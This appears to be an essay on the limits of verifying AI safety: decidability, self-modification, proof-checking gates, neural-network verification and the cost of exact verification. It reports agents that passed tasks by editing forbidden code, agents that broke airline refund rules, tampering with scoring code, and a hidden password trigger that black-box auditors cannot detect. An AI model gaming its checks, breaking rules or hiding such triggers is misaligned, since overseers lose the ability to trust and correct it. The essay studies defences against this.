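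Their remedy is a global step counter, which forces the whole agent into a final state that it cannot leave. This final state may be a small group of states that the agent keeps moving between. They suggest at most about 32 states, so that specialists can study each one.

They also propose to write the limit into the agent's objective:

*U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)*

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the agent maximises U and can stop the cost from growing by halting. Whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers wrote down is the "inner alignment" problem, which their paper is about, so they can't assume the answer. A counter outside the model can enforce halting whatever objective the model pursues.

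Even with a reliable counter, a judge that waits for the final output checks too late if the agent sends emails or moves money, because such an agent acts in every round. The judge has to examine each action before the agent carries it out, together with the record of earlier actions, since a thousand small transfers can move as much money as one large transfer.

When a specification forbids an act and the judge checks each action, the agent as a whole does not need to halt. Each round has to finish so that there is an action to check, but the loop can go on for years. This is useful because we want many systems, such as the software that controls a power grid, to run indefinitely.

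### Every finite machine at once

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It concerns first-order sentences, which describe objects and the relations between them using phrases like "for every object" and "there is an object". Some of these sentences are true in every finite structure but not in every infinite one. For example, "a line of one or more objects has a last object" is true of any finite line but false of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Trakhtenbrot showed that no procedure can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

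The proof again translates the halting problem. For any Turing machine and input, we write a sentence that describes a complete run on a grid of times and tape cells. It states what the tape contains at the start, how each moment follows from the one before, and that the machine reaches its halting state. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine halts, so the machine runs forever exactly when the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. A procedure that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore let us list the machines that run forever, which the previous section showed is impossible.

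According to Gumbau Mezquita, if machines are finite and always halt, exhaustive search can check a single fixed configuration, but no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations. This is right as a reply to the broad claim that halting makes alignment decidable, and it is close to what program f shows.

Applied to particular systems, the claim repeats the mistake people made with the 2021 containment proof, because a system's builder has only one sentence to prove. The sentence about the line is true in all finite structures, and we can prove it in a few lines by induction on the number of objects. The same proof for the masked program also works for every computer that runs the program correctly, regardless of memory size.

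Gumbau Mezquita demands a guarantee over all configurations because self-modification might produce any of them, so the reply depends on what one can prove about systems that change.

### Whether safety survives the next change

The paper represents self-modification as a function Φ that takes a program's text and returns the text of its successor. Φ always finishes, and the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, not on how its code is written. Let P be the desired property, and suppose that a program that loops forever lacks it.

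The theorem applies when Φ turns the looping program into another program that lacks P and turns at least one program that has P into one that lacks it. No procedure can then decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor under Φ both have P or both lack it.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "Φ leaves its status unchanged." This is a semantic property of programs, and it is non-trivial because the looping program has it and the spoiled program lacks it. Gumbau Mezquita describes the result as Rice's theorem applied one level up.

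A corollary makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can take a program already known to have P and decide whether its successor will have P. This doesn't follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, P is the property of halting on every input. A program's successor does what the original did on input 0 and loops forever on all other inputs. So no successor has P, and for programs known to have P, an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidability in the theorem comes entirely from not knowing which of the original programs have P.

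We can repair the corollary by choosing a different Φ. Call a program safe if it never returns 1 on an even input, and let its successor return on input 2n what the original returns on input 2n + 1. Consider a program that returns 0 on every even input and f(n) on input 2n + 1, where f is the program above that runs T for n steps. This program is safe, and its successor is safe exactly when T never halts on I. So for this kind of self-modification, no checker can tell which safe programs will have safe successors. The phenomenon Gumbau Mezquita describes is real, but like the others it concerns a procedure that must work for every program.

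A certificate can last even if the system never stops changing its behaviour. The paper concludes the opposite, and adds that a system that does eventually stop is by definition narrow AI. Suppose a program is safe if it always answers and never answers 1, and each self-modification adds one to every answer. Both conditions of the theorem hold, because the looping program stays as it is, and the program that always answers 0 is safe but turns into one that always answers 1. If the starting program always answers 2, its successors answer 3, then 4, then 5. The behaviour changes at every step, but every version is provably safe because its answer is always greater than 1.

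A counting program is far from general intelligence, and it shows only that a program can change without invalidating its certificate. Whether a certificate still holds depends on what one can prove about the changes.

Gumbau Mezquita also writes that nobody can renew the certificate before the change, when it would be needed. But Φ is computable, so a developer can compute the successor's text and try to certify it before running it. The paper describes a risky period in which the new version is running while it is still being checked, but notes that a system that waits for the result has no such period.

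### Accepting only proved changes

Suppose that a fixed piece of software, the gate, controls which version of a system runs. It installs a proposed successor only if the proposal comes with a valid proof that the successor never commits the forbidden act. Suppose also that no version can alter or bypass the gate, and that the axioms used in the proofs are true. Then every version is safe, by induction:

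1. The first version is safe, because the developers proved it safe before starting it.
2. Suppose version t is running. The only way to version t + 1 is through the gate, which has checked a proof that version t + 1 is safe. So version t + 1 is safe.
3. It follows that all versions are safe, however many there are and however much they differ.

The second step relies on the gate rather than on a forecast of what the system will become, so the undecidability of such forecasts does not affect it. If the system proposes a change that nobody can show to be safe, the gate rejects it and the old version keeps running.

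Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting Φ to a small set of permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. Gumbau Mezquita is more dismissive of requiring a proof for each change, arguing that nothing guarantees in general that the renewed check is correct. But a gate that checks proofs is sound, though incomplete, if its axioms are true and its code is correct.

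The gate also lets the series of supervisors end with a small fixed program that people can examine, even if finding the proofs it checks takes a system far more capable than any person. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an adequate supervisor for a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on forever. This argument depends on a weaker supervisor seeing only a limited set of behaviours, so that the system can misbehave outside that set. That is true of black-box checking, but a proof can cover all inputs at once, and a simple program can check it.

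A system that rewrites its code only when it can prove the change is an improvement must forgo improvements it cannot prove. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the purest design of this kind. A Gödel machine starts with a method for acting in the world and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment, and a utility function that measures success. When the search program proves that a rewrite would bring higher utility than leaving the code unchanged, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the search program.

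This is stricter than our gate, because the rewrite must be provably useful and not merely harmless. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even a machine with unlimited resources has to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, and that a realistic machine also misses those it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. He thinks this should not worry us, since people cannot do much without a proof either, but this overlooks that people constantly adopt changes on the strength of tests and experience. Every new version of a large language model is such a change, and a developer who insisted on proofs of usefulness would have to give up all of them.

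Letting a system replace its own gate creates another problem. Suppose a version proposes a successor with a new gate that accepts proofs from the same axioms. To show that all later versions will be safe, the system has to show that whatever the new gate accepts is safe. This means using the axioms to prove that they prove only true things about safety, and the previous section explained why a sound system of this kind cannot prove its own soundness. A fixed gate avoids the problem because each proof concerns only what one version does, and the people who installed the gate trust its axioms and carry out the induction themselves.

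Two recent systems rewrite themselves under fixed checks of this sort, and neither needs a proof about the inside of a neural network. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that writes mathematical proofs for the proof assistant Lean and rewrites its own code, including code close to the part that scores it. A fixed runtime ignores the agent's reports of success and rechecks each returned proof with a trusted copy of Lean. It also protects its own files and reverts or rejects any tampering it detects. However the agent changes itself, a false proof doesn't count as a solution. This guarantee is about the results, and it would hold even if a rewrite made the agent useless.

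Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, go further and also verify the agent's program. A language model acting as planner writes agent programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. These programs call other models, and each call has a contract that its output must satisfy. A wrapper checks the output against the contract. If the output fails, the wrapper sends the model a description of the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a simple fallback program that the verifier has already shown to satisfy the contract. The wrapper works like the mask of Melo and colleagues, except that it allows several attempts before using the substitute.

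The contract holds whatever the model's weights are, so further training cannot break it. The verifier uses the contracts to prove that the whole agent program meets the user's specification, and a new program from the planner joins the pool of candidates only after it passes. The programs and the weights can therefore keep changing without losing the guarantee. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their wrapper does not reduce what the models can compute in principle. With enough reasoning steps and suitable weights, a wrapped model can still simulate any Turing machine, so it is hard to call such a system narrow in Gumbau Mezquita's sense.

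In one test by Banerjee and colleagues, the agent had to add annotations to Dafny programs so that the verifier could prove them correct. Earlier agents had sometimes passed by changing the program itself, which the specification forbade. The new agent succeeded on 97.0% of the programs, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative, and never broke the specification. In another test, agents served airline customers under rules about refunds and bookings. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which unconstrained agents broke rules of this kind in 68–76% of interactions. Their own agent, which used a small open model, broke none and completed 52.6% of the tasks.

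The agent failed almost half of the airline tasks while obeying every rule. Banerjee and colleagues observe that many programs that satisfy a specification are nearly useless for the task. For example, the fallback in the annotation test returns the original program without annotations. The method also needs a fallback for every contract, and it assumes that the checkers and library functions supplied by the user are correct and always finish. These are substantial but ordinary engineering conditions, and none of them requires the system to stop changing.

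### What a language costs if every program in it halts

Requiring programs to halt has its own drawback, which programming-language theorists have studied closely. Robert Harper's textbook chapter *System PCF of Recursive Functions* compares two small languages, T and PCF. T's type checker accepts only programs that halt. In PCF, programmers can write any recursion but must make sure themselves that it ends.

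Harper's example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In PCF, the program takes four short equations, which repeatedly subtract the smaller number from the larger until one of them is zero. It halts because the sum of the two numbers keeps shrinking, but the code doesn't contain that reasoning. The only loop in T counts down by one each time. One can still write the program in T, but it needs something like a built-in countdown timer, which makes it slower and harder to write. Libraries can hide the awkwardness, and more expressive languages in which every program halts can remove much of the slowdown.

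No language in which all programs halt can express its own interpreter, however expressive the language is. Suppose one could, and let U(p, n) return the result of running program p on input n, with program texts encoded as numbers. Then the language also contains the program D(n) = U(n, n) + 1. Let d be the number that encodes D. Running D on d gives D(d) = U(d, d) + 1 = D(d) + 1, which is impossible for a program that halts. An agent confined to such a language therefore cannot run every program in that language to completion. It can still run any of them for a limited number of steps, so agents that execute code lose little.

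The second limit concerns program length, and Manuel Blum proved it in 1967. For any language L in which all programs halt, and any computable rate of growth g, such as g(s) = 2^(2^s), there is a function that has a program of some length s in PCF and also has a program in L, but every program for it in L is longer than g(s) characters. For s = 10, this g(s) has 309 digits.

We can see why by writing the short program, b. It contains its own length s, or works it out from its own text.

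```
b(n):
    list all programs in L with at most g(s) characters
    if the list has an n-th program:
        run it on n and return its result plus 1
    return 0
```

Every program in L halts, so b halts too. Its answer on n differs from that of the n-th listed program, so no listed program computes the same function as b. Any program in L that computes this function must be longer than g(s) characters. Such a program exists because the function is a finite table of values followed by zeros, and L can store the table.

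Harper's explanation for the difference is that the termination proof has to be part of the code in a language like T but can stay outside it in PCF. Even so, a proof kept outside the code can be long. If we count a program and a proof that it halts as one text, these texts also form a language in which everything halts, as long as the proofs are sound. Blum's theorem therefore applies to them too. Some functions have short programs in PCF, but whenever a program for one of them comes with a proof that it halts, either the program or the proof is enormous.

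The function b is as contrived as program d, and the theorem doesn't show how much of a burden guaranteed halting would be for useful functions. The divisor example better reflects what programmers experience, which is inconvenience and some loss of speed. The burden is also specific to guaranteeing halting, since a guard against a recognisable act adds only a few lines to any program.

A neural network that does a fixed amount of work for each token always finishes its step. Developers chose to run it in a loop, which might never halt, because longer reasoning and repeated attempts gave better results. A step counter guarantees that the loop halts, and a generous limit preserves most of that benefit. Agents already run on limited budgets of tokens and money, so a counter restricts them very little.

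## Verifying neural networks, where the limit is cost and not undecidability

A language model with fixed weights reads a limited number of tokens, does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each one, and stores every number with limited precision. It has finitely many possible inputs, so the exhaustive check from the previous section would work in principle. Rice's theorem concerns programs that can carry out any computation on inputs of any length, so it does not apply to such a model. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) accepts this for deployed language models but argues that nobody can certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs.

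The obstacle is again the amount of computation required. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible inputs, and current models have much longer contexts. So the practical question is how much a checker can prove without trying every input.

### Putting the model in a loop

Undecidability can return when the model runs in an open-ended loop with external memory. In such an agent, the model can act as a Turing machine's table of rules, and its files or growing transcript can act as the tape. Agarwal cites proofs that some transformers (the architecture behind language models) can simulate any Turing machine under suitable conditions, such as unlimited room for intermediate text. No algorithm can decide, for every agent of this idealised kind, whether it will ever commit a forbidden act. A real agent has a finite disk, so the question is decidable,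 but only in principle, as with any real computer.

A proof about a single step can still cover the whole loop. If someone proves that the model never outputs the command "delete all files" in any context it can read, then the agent never outputs that command in any round, however long it runs and whatever it has written to memory. The proof doesn't rule out other commands that delete the files one at a time.

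### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal presents the problem of running time as a trilemma. A verifier receives an AI system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". Ideally it would be sound, complete and fast, where fast means that its running time is at most some fixed power of the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). According to the paper, a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

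Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Methods that compute rough bounds on a network's output are sound and fast but fail to certify some good networks. A verifier that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast but useless, because it also approves every misaligned system. Agarwal puts today's benchmarks and red-teaming in this last group because they are fast but do not guarantee soundness.

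The paper supports the trilemma with two arguments that it calls independent. The first is that exact verification is computationally hard, and the second is that no finite number of queries can establish how a system behaves on infinitely many inputs.

The query argument's example is a classifier with threshold θ, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. The classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that queries only inputs outside that range gets the same answers from both. If it is sound, it must reject both, including the aligned one.

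But a white-box verifier of this classifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. It is sound and complete, and it finishes in one step. Under Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, but the proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only through queries.

Even a black-box verifier does well here if it has the specification, because it can query x = 0.05. If the output is 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the verifier rejects the system, and the only aligned system it loses is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Under Agarwal's lower bound, however, a sound verifier that makes n queries wrongly rejects the aligned systems in a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide. The proof places the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the widest gap left by the queries, after the verifier has chosen them, so the bound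 applies to a verifier that chooses its queries without the specification.

Queries do fail when a single bad input is enough to make a system unsafe. For example, a model might behave well unless the user enters one secret password. A verifier that can only query the model has to try every possible input before it can rule this out, so with 10^5000 inputs a sound black-box certifier will never approve anything. This is a problem for outside auditors without access to the weights, and a good reason to give them access.

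Agarwal also writes that the query argument would survive a proof that P = NP, an open question about fast algorithms. Such a proof would remove the trilemma for white-box verification of the networks in the paper's first argument, because it would give a sound and complete verifier that runs in polynomial time. The trilemma for white-box verifiers therefore depends entirely on computational hardness.

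### Translating logic puzzles into networks

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that a verification question about ReLU networks is NP-complete. Each neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The question is whether any input in a given box makes the output break a given linear condition, such as "the output is at least 0.5".

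A problem is in NP if anyone who has a solution can confirm it quickly. Here the solution is an input that breaks the condition, and we confirm it by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because every problem in NP can be translated into any of them. A fast method for any one of them would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, which would mean P = NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

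We can see where the hardness comes from by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is 3-SAT. It gives us variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause just given, we add the neuron

relu(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

which outputs 1 if the assignment breaks the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. The network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so we also need to discourage fractions. For each variable we add two neurons that together compute

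t(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − ½)

which is the distance from x to the nearest whole number. Let F be the sum of all these terms.

If some assignment satisfies every clause, F is 0 at that assignment. If no assignment does, F is at least 1 everywhere in the box. To see why, round each variable of any input to the nearest whole number, and let T be the total distance moved. The rounded assignment breaks some clause, so that clause's neuron outputs 1 there. Moving back to the original input lowers that output by at most T, but the t terms add T, so F is still at least 1. Verifying that F stays above ½ therefore shows that the puzzle has no solution.

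The network for F has a single layer of neurons and one output, so verification can be hard even for shallow networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks of this shape over any input region that is not flat. The hardness also doesn't depend on finely tuned weights, because the minimum of F is either 0 or at least 1, and slightly changing the weights does not close that gap. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues this point more generally.

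Each neuron is either on (z positive) or off. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and we can use linear programming to check whether any input that produces this pattern breaks the condition. With k neurons, an exact solver has at most 2^k patterns to check, so the question is decidable even if the inputs are real numbers with unlimited precision.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and it does not hold for every property. For example, whether a network gives a positive output on the input 0 is a non-trivial property of what the network computes, since some networks do and others do not, yet we can check it by running the network once. Rice's theorem therefore has no counterpart for computational complexity, contrary to Agarwal's claim that deciding "any non-trivial alignment property" is NP-hard for these networks.

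### Whether capability makes verification harder

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws a more sweeping conclusion from the same kind of hardness. The computational part of its five "pillars of impossibility" is that verifying the safety of a policy (a function from inputs to outputs) is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions about the absence of a violation. Yao assumes that more capable systems can express more functions, and infers that verification gets exponentially harder as AI becomes more capable. Developers would then have to limit capability, accept risks that nobody can rule out, or invent safety methods that do not check behaviour against a specification.

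The inference mixes up the worst case over inputs and the worst case over policies. Yao reasonably requires that a safe system cause no catastrophe on any input. But coNP-completeness is about the worst case over policies, and a developer has to verify only one policy and can choose which.

Yao's definitions make that choice easy. Harm is a function H of the output alone, and an output is safe if its harm is 0. The mask of Melo and colleagues therefore makes any policy safe, however expressive, if it uses H to judge outputs. But somebody has to write H as a program, and Yao's argument is stronger here. Yao begins by observing that we use machine learning because we cannot list all the rules for good behaviour, and that we would need those rules to define safety. That is a problem of specification, though, and the speed of verification does not affect it.

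Yao also says that the hardness remains if some error is acceptable, but this depends on what error means. The paper defines alignment error as the share of inputs on which the policy acts unsafely. If a share of 1% is acceptable, 459 random inputs without a failure are enough to rule out a higher share with 99% confidence, and no theorem about coNP prevents this. The paper's other notion, ε-robust safety, requires that every input and everything near it lead to a safe output. Since every input is near itself, this is the same as perfect safety, so a proof that it is hard to verify doesn't show that verification stays hard when some error is acceptable.

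### Fast bounds that are sometimes too loose

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to verify a network soundly and quickly. We send a range of inputs through the network at once and compute lower and upper bounds on the value of each neuron.

For x between 0 and 1, the function relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives the range [0, 1] for each relu(x), and therefore [−1, 1] for their difference. This bound is correct but very loose, because the method doesn't account for the fact that both terms use the same x.

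We can tighten the result by cutting the input range into n equal pieces. On the piece from k/n to (k+1)/n, each term lies between k/n and (k+1)/n, so the difference lies in [−1/n, 1/n]. With 100 pieces we can prove that the output stays within 0.01 of zero. We cannot prove that it is exactly zero with any finite number of pieces, so the method is incomplete.

The computation needed for cutting grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs, each cut into 100 pieces, give 10 billion boxes. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and cutting each range just once would give about 10^925 boxes.

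Better methods remember more about where the numbers came from. They bound each neuron by straight lines in x instead of by two constants. For x between 0 and 1 the neuron is always on, so relu(x) is simply x, and the difference comes out as exactly 0 without any cutting. The interesting case is x between −1 and 1, where the neuron may be on or off. Here relu(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line ax, for any slope a from 0 to 1. The difference is therefore at most

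(x + 1)/2 − ax = ½ + (½ − a)x

A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1, no better than interval arithmetic, but a slope of ½ gives a bound of ½. If the solver then splits the problem at x = 0, the neuron is always inactive on one side and always active on the other, and the bound is exactly 0 on both sides.

The leading tools search for the best slopes, then split on neurons that could be either on or off, and repeat until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time. The running time depends mainly on how many of these undecided neurons matter for the property. In the worst case, each one doubles the work and the tool must check all 2^k patterns, but one good bound can cover an enormous number of patterns at once.

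In an experiment that the paper presents as confirming the trilemma, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 neurons to output at least 0.5 on a square region, then tried to certify this with plain interval arithmetic. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square and gave no answer for boxes covering 64% or more. For the full square, it could prove only that the output is at least 0.0002.

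This shows only that interval arithmetic is loose, not that the network is hard to verify. Each of the 32 neurons switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines divide the plane into at most 529 regions. The network is linear in each region, so checking the corners of every region gives an exact answer almost immediately. That answer might be "unsafe", meaning the property is false somewhere in the square, since the network was right on only 95% of the grid points used to test it.

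### What current tools can verify

The best public evidence on these tools comes from an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores zero for giving no answer, so the rules strongly favour soundness over completeness. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026.

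These are some of the problem sets:

| Problem set | Parameters | What the tool has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | Whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable within a region |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | Whether a safety certificate for a control system holds in every state within given bounds |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Whether a sentence classifier gives the right class throughout a box around a sentence's rewordings |
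| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Whether collision-avoidance networks for aircraft satisfy ten properties of their turn advisories |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | Whether an image keeps its label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Whether an image keeps its label when one or more pixels change slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. The tools have improved considerably on older problems. When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks, single properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each property. These networks have 300 neurons, each either on or off, which gives 2^300 possible patterns, or about 10^90. The tools can still verify these networks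 because they rarely need to check more than a tiny fraction of the patterns.

Verification tools check narrower properties on larger networks. They check properties across every state of a system only for networks with a few thousand parameters and a handful of inputs. For large image networks, they check one picture at a time, under very small changes to it. A certificate that one photograph of a cat keeps its label under those changes is useful for research, but it doesn't cover any other photograph.

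The competition has included only small transformers. The two in the ViT set have two or three layers and three attention heads each, and they replace layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. They label about 60% of images correctly on a test where ordinary networks exceed 95%. Other problem sets contain larger transformers that generate images, in networks of up to 68 million parameters, but these networks have only five inputs. The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than 10 million times as many as the transformers in the ViT set.

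The safeNLP problems are the closest to questions about chatbots. One of the two networks detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that the system can answer honestly. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The tools verify only the small network, not the language model. The proof covers a box around the number lists of some rewordings that the researchers generated, and nobody has proved that other rewordings fall inside the box. Kaulen and colleagues include the suggestion that such verified classifiers could serve as filters for larger systems. That seems the most promising use, as long as people understand that the proof may not cover every sentence with the same meaning.

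Developers can also make a network easier or harder to verify without changing what it does. The Relusplitter problem set contains existing networks rewritten so that more neurons could be either on or off. Each rewritten network computes exactly the same function as the original but is harder for tools to verify. This is the practical counterpart of program d and the empty loop, where a certifier approved one text and failed to approve another with the same behaviour. Training can make networks easier to verify, and several teams train networks specifically so that tools can compute tight bounds on them. Nobody does this for frontier language models, and the miniature transformers suggest that it would reduce their accuracy.

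The verifiers can be wrong. To test them, the organisers included networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles, much like F above, because they knew in advance which puzzles had solutions. Another set contained only unsafe networks with carefully hidden counterexamples, so any certificate of safety pointed to a bug in the verifier. SobolBox gave the most wrong or unsupported answers, 55 compared with five for the next worst tool. It is a black-box tool that samples inputs and, by its own description, offers high confidence without soundness, so we should expect such errors given the password example.

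Rounding caused a subtler problem. Some counterexamples broke the property on one computer but satisfied it on another, because the two machines rounded intermediate results differently. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth of breaking the property, SobolBox's error count rose to 437, and three tools that previously had few or no errors had between 17 and 20. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold when the network runs on a chip, unless the tool accounts for rounding.

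### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Exact verification is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. To establish how much more than polynomial time it needs, researchers relied on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

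On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ETH is false. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, which contradicts ETH. The result also refutes SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis. OpenAI also released a formal proof in Lean of a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, also formalised in Lean.

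Some lower bounds for network verification are therefore no longer supported. One example is the bound from our translation of 3-SAT into F. The hardest puzzles need only a number of clauses proportional to the number of variables, n, so the number of neurons in F is also proportional to n. ETH would then imply that every sound and complete verifier takes time exponential in the number of neurons. Without ETH, we can conclude only that the time is more than polynomial, and that still assumes P ≠ NP.

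A layer of k neurons divides a space with d inputs into at most about k^d regions, and a solver can go through them one by one, as with the 529 regions above. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that such enumeration is "basically best possible" in its dependence on d, but that conclusion assumed ETH. Weng and colleagues also introduced ETH in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), when they studied how hard it is even to approximate the smallest change to an input that fools a network. Any running-time bound they drew from ETH now lacks support, but their results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

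The refutation of ETH removes the proofs that relied on it, but Fortnow points out that its consequences may still hold. Nobody has yet turned the refutation into a faster verifier, and there are two reasons not to expect one soon.

The translation in this section runs from 3-SAT to networks, but a faster verifier would need one in the opposite direction. Translating a network into 3-SAT means describing every multiplication bit by bit. For an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters, at very roughly a thousand variables per multiplication, this gives about 13 million variables in place of 300 neurons that are each on or off. Fortnow makes the same point about other well-known problems, such as the travelling salesman, for which the new algorithm offers no improvement.

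The other reason is that the algorithm starts to help only on extremely large puzzles. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version with the best bound simply tries all the possibilities on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms.

NP-completeness results still hold, because they are about translations between problems and were proved without ETH. P versus NP is also still open. Fortnow noted in his earlier post *Open No More* (2026) that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI released at the start of October came any closer to settling it, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is still far from polynomial. The computational half of Agarwal's trilemma is therefore unchanged.

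But the refutation illustrates that limits on computing time are less secure than undecidability. Agarwal writes that neither barrier will "eventually be engineered away", but for the computational barrier that claim rests on a conjecture. If someone proved that P = NP with a practical algorithm, exact verification of large networks could become routine. The halting problem would still be undecidable, because Turing's proof places no limit on how long a checker may run.

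## Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

Ordinary software should be easier to verify than a neural network, because a programmer usually had a reason for each line and a proof can use that reason. Until recently, though, very little software came with a proof, because experts needed years to write one. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem reported that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved security properties of test programs from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) concludes that proofs are no longer impractical for most real projects. The project is a good test of what undecidability prevents in practice, because most of the libraries' programmers never expected anyone to attempt a proof.

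### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to find ones that make it crash. To test a library this way, developers write a small program, called the entry point, that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for example to a function that decodes images.

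Anthropic and Theorem replaced the testing with a proof for each of 239 of these entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is an attempt to use memory the program should not touch, and an assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code and expects always to hold.

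There are more than 10^150,000,000 inputs under 64 MB. A fuzzer that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have reached about 4 × 10^26. A proof can cover them all because it follows the reasoning in the code instead of running it. Here is a small made-up example, in which the first byte of a file gives the length of the record that follows:

```
read_record(data, size):
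    if size = 0: return
    n := data[0]                # a number from 0 to 255
    for i from 1 to n:
        out[i] := data[i]
```

The array *data* has positions 0 to size − 1, and *out* has positions 0 to 255. To prove that the loop stays within both arrays, we need to show that i ≤ 255 and i < size on every pass. The first condition holds because i ≤ n, and n is a single byte. But nothing in the code guarantees the second, so the proof fails at that step, which reveals the bug. If the file contains only the byte 200, the program reads 200 bytes beyond the end of the file.

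The patch is one line before the loop, "if n ≥ size: return". Now i ≤ n < size on every pass, which completes the proof for files of every length. A fuzzer would find this bug almost immediately, but it can run for years without finding one that only a rare combination of values triggers. Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs in these libraries that had gone undetected for years. Claude patched bugs as it found them, so some of the proofs apply to corrected versions of the code.

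### Who has to be trusted

Claude writes the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant whose small central part, the kernel, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) predicted this division of labour in *Prediction*, a blog post on AI and formal verification. It doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Claude and the kernel together are therefore a certifier in the sense used here. The certifier is sound if the kernel is, whatever Claude's motives or mistakes, and it gives no answer when Claude fails to find a proof.

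The exhaustive search described earlier would eventually find any proof that exists, but there are about 10^198 possible texts of just 100 characters. Claude may miss some proofs that this search would find, but it finds many others within weeks.

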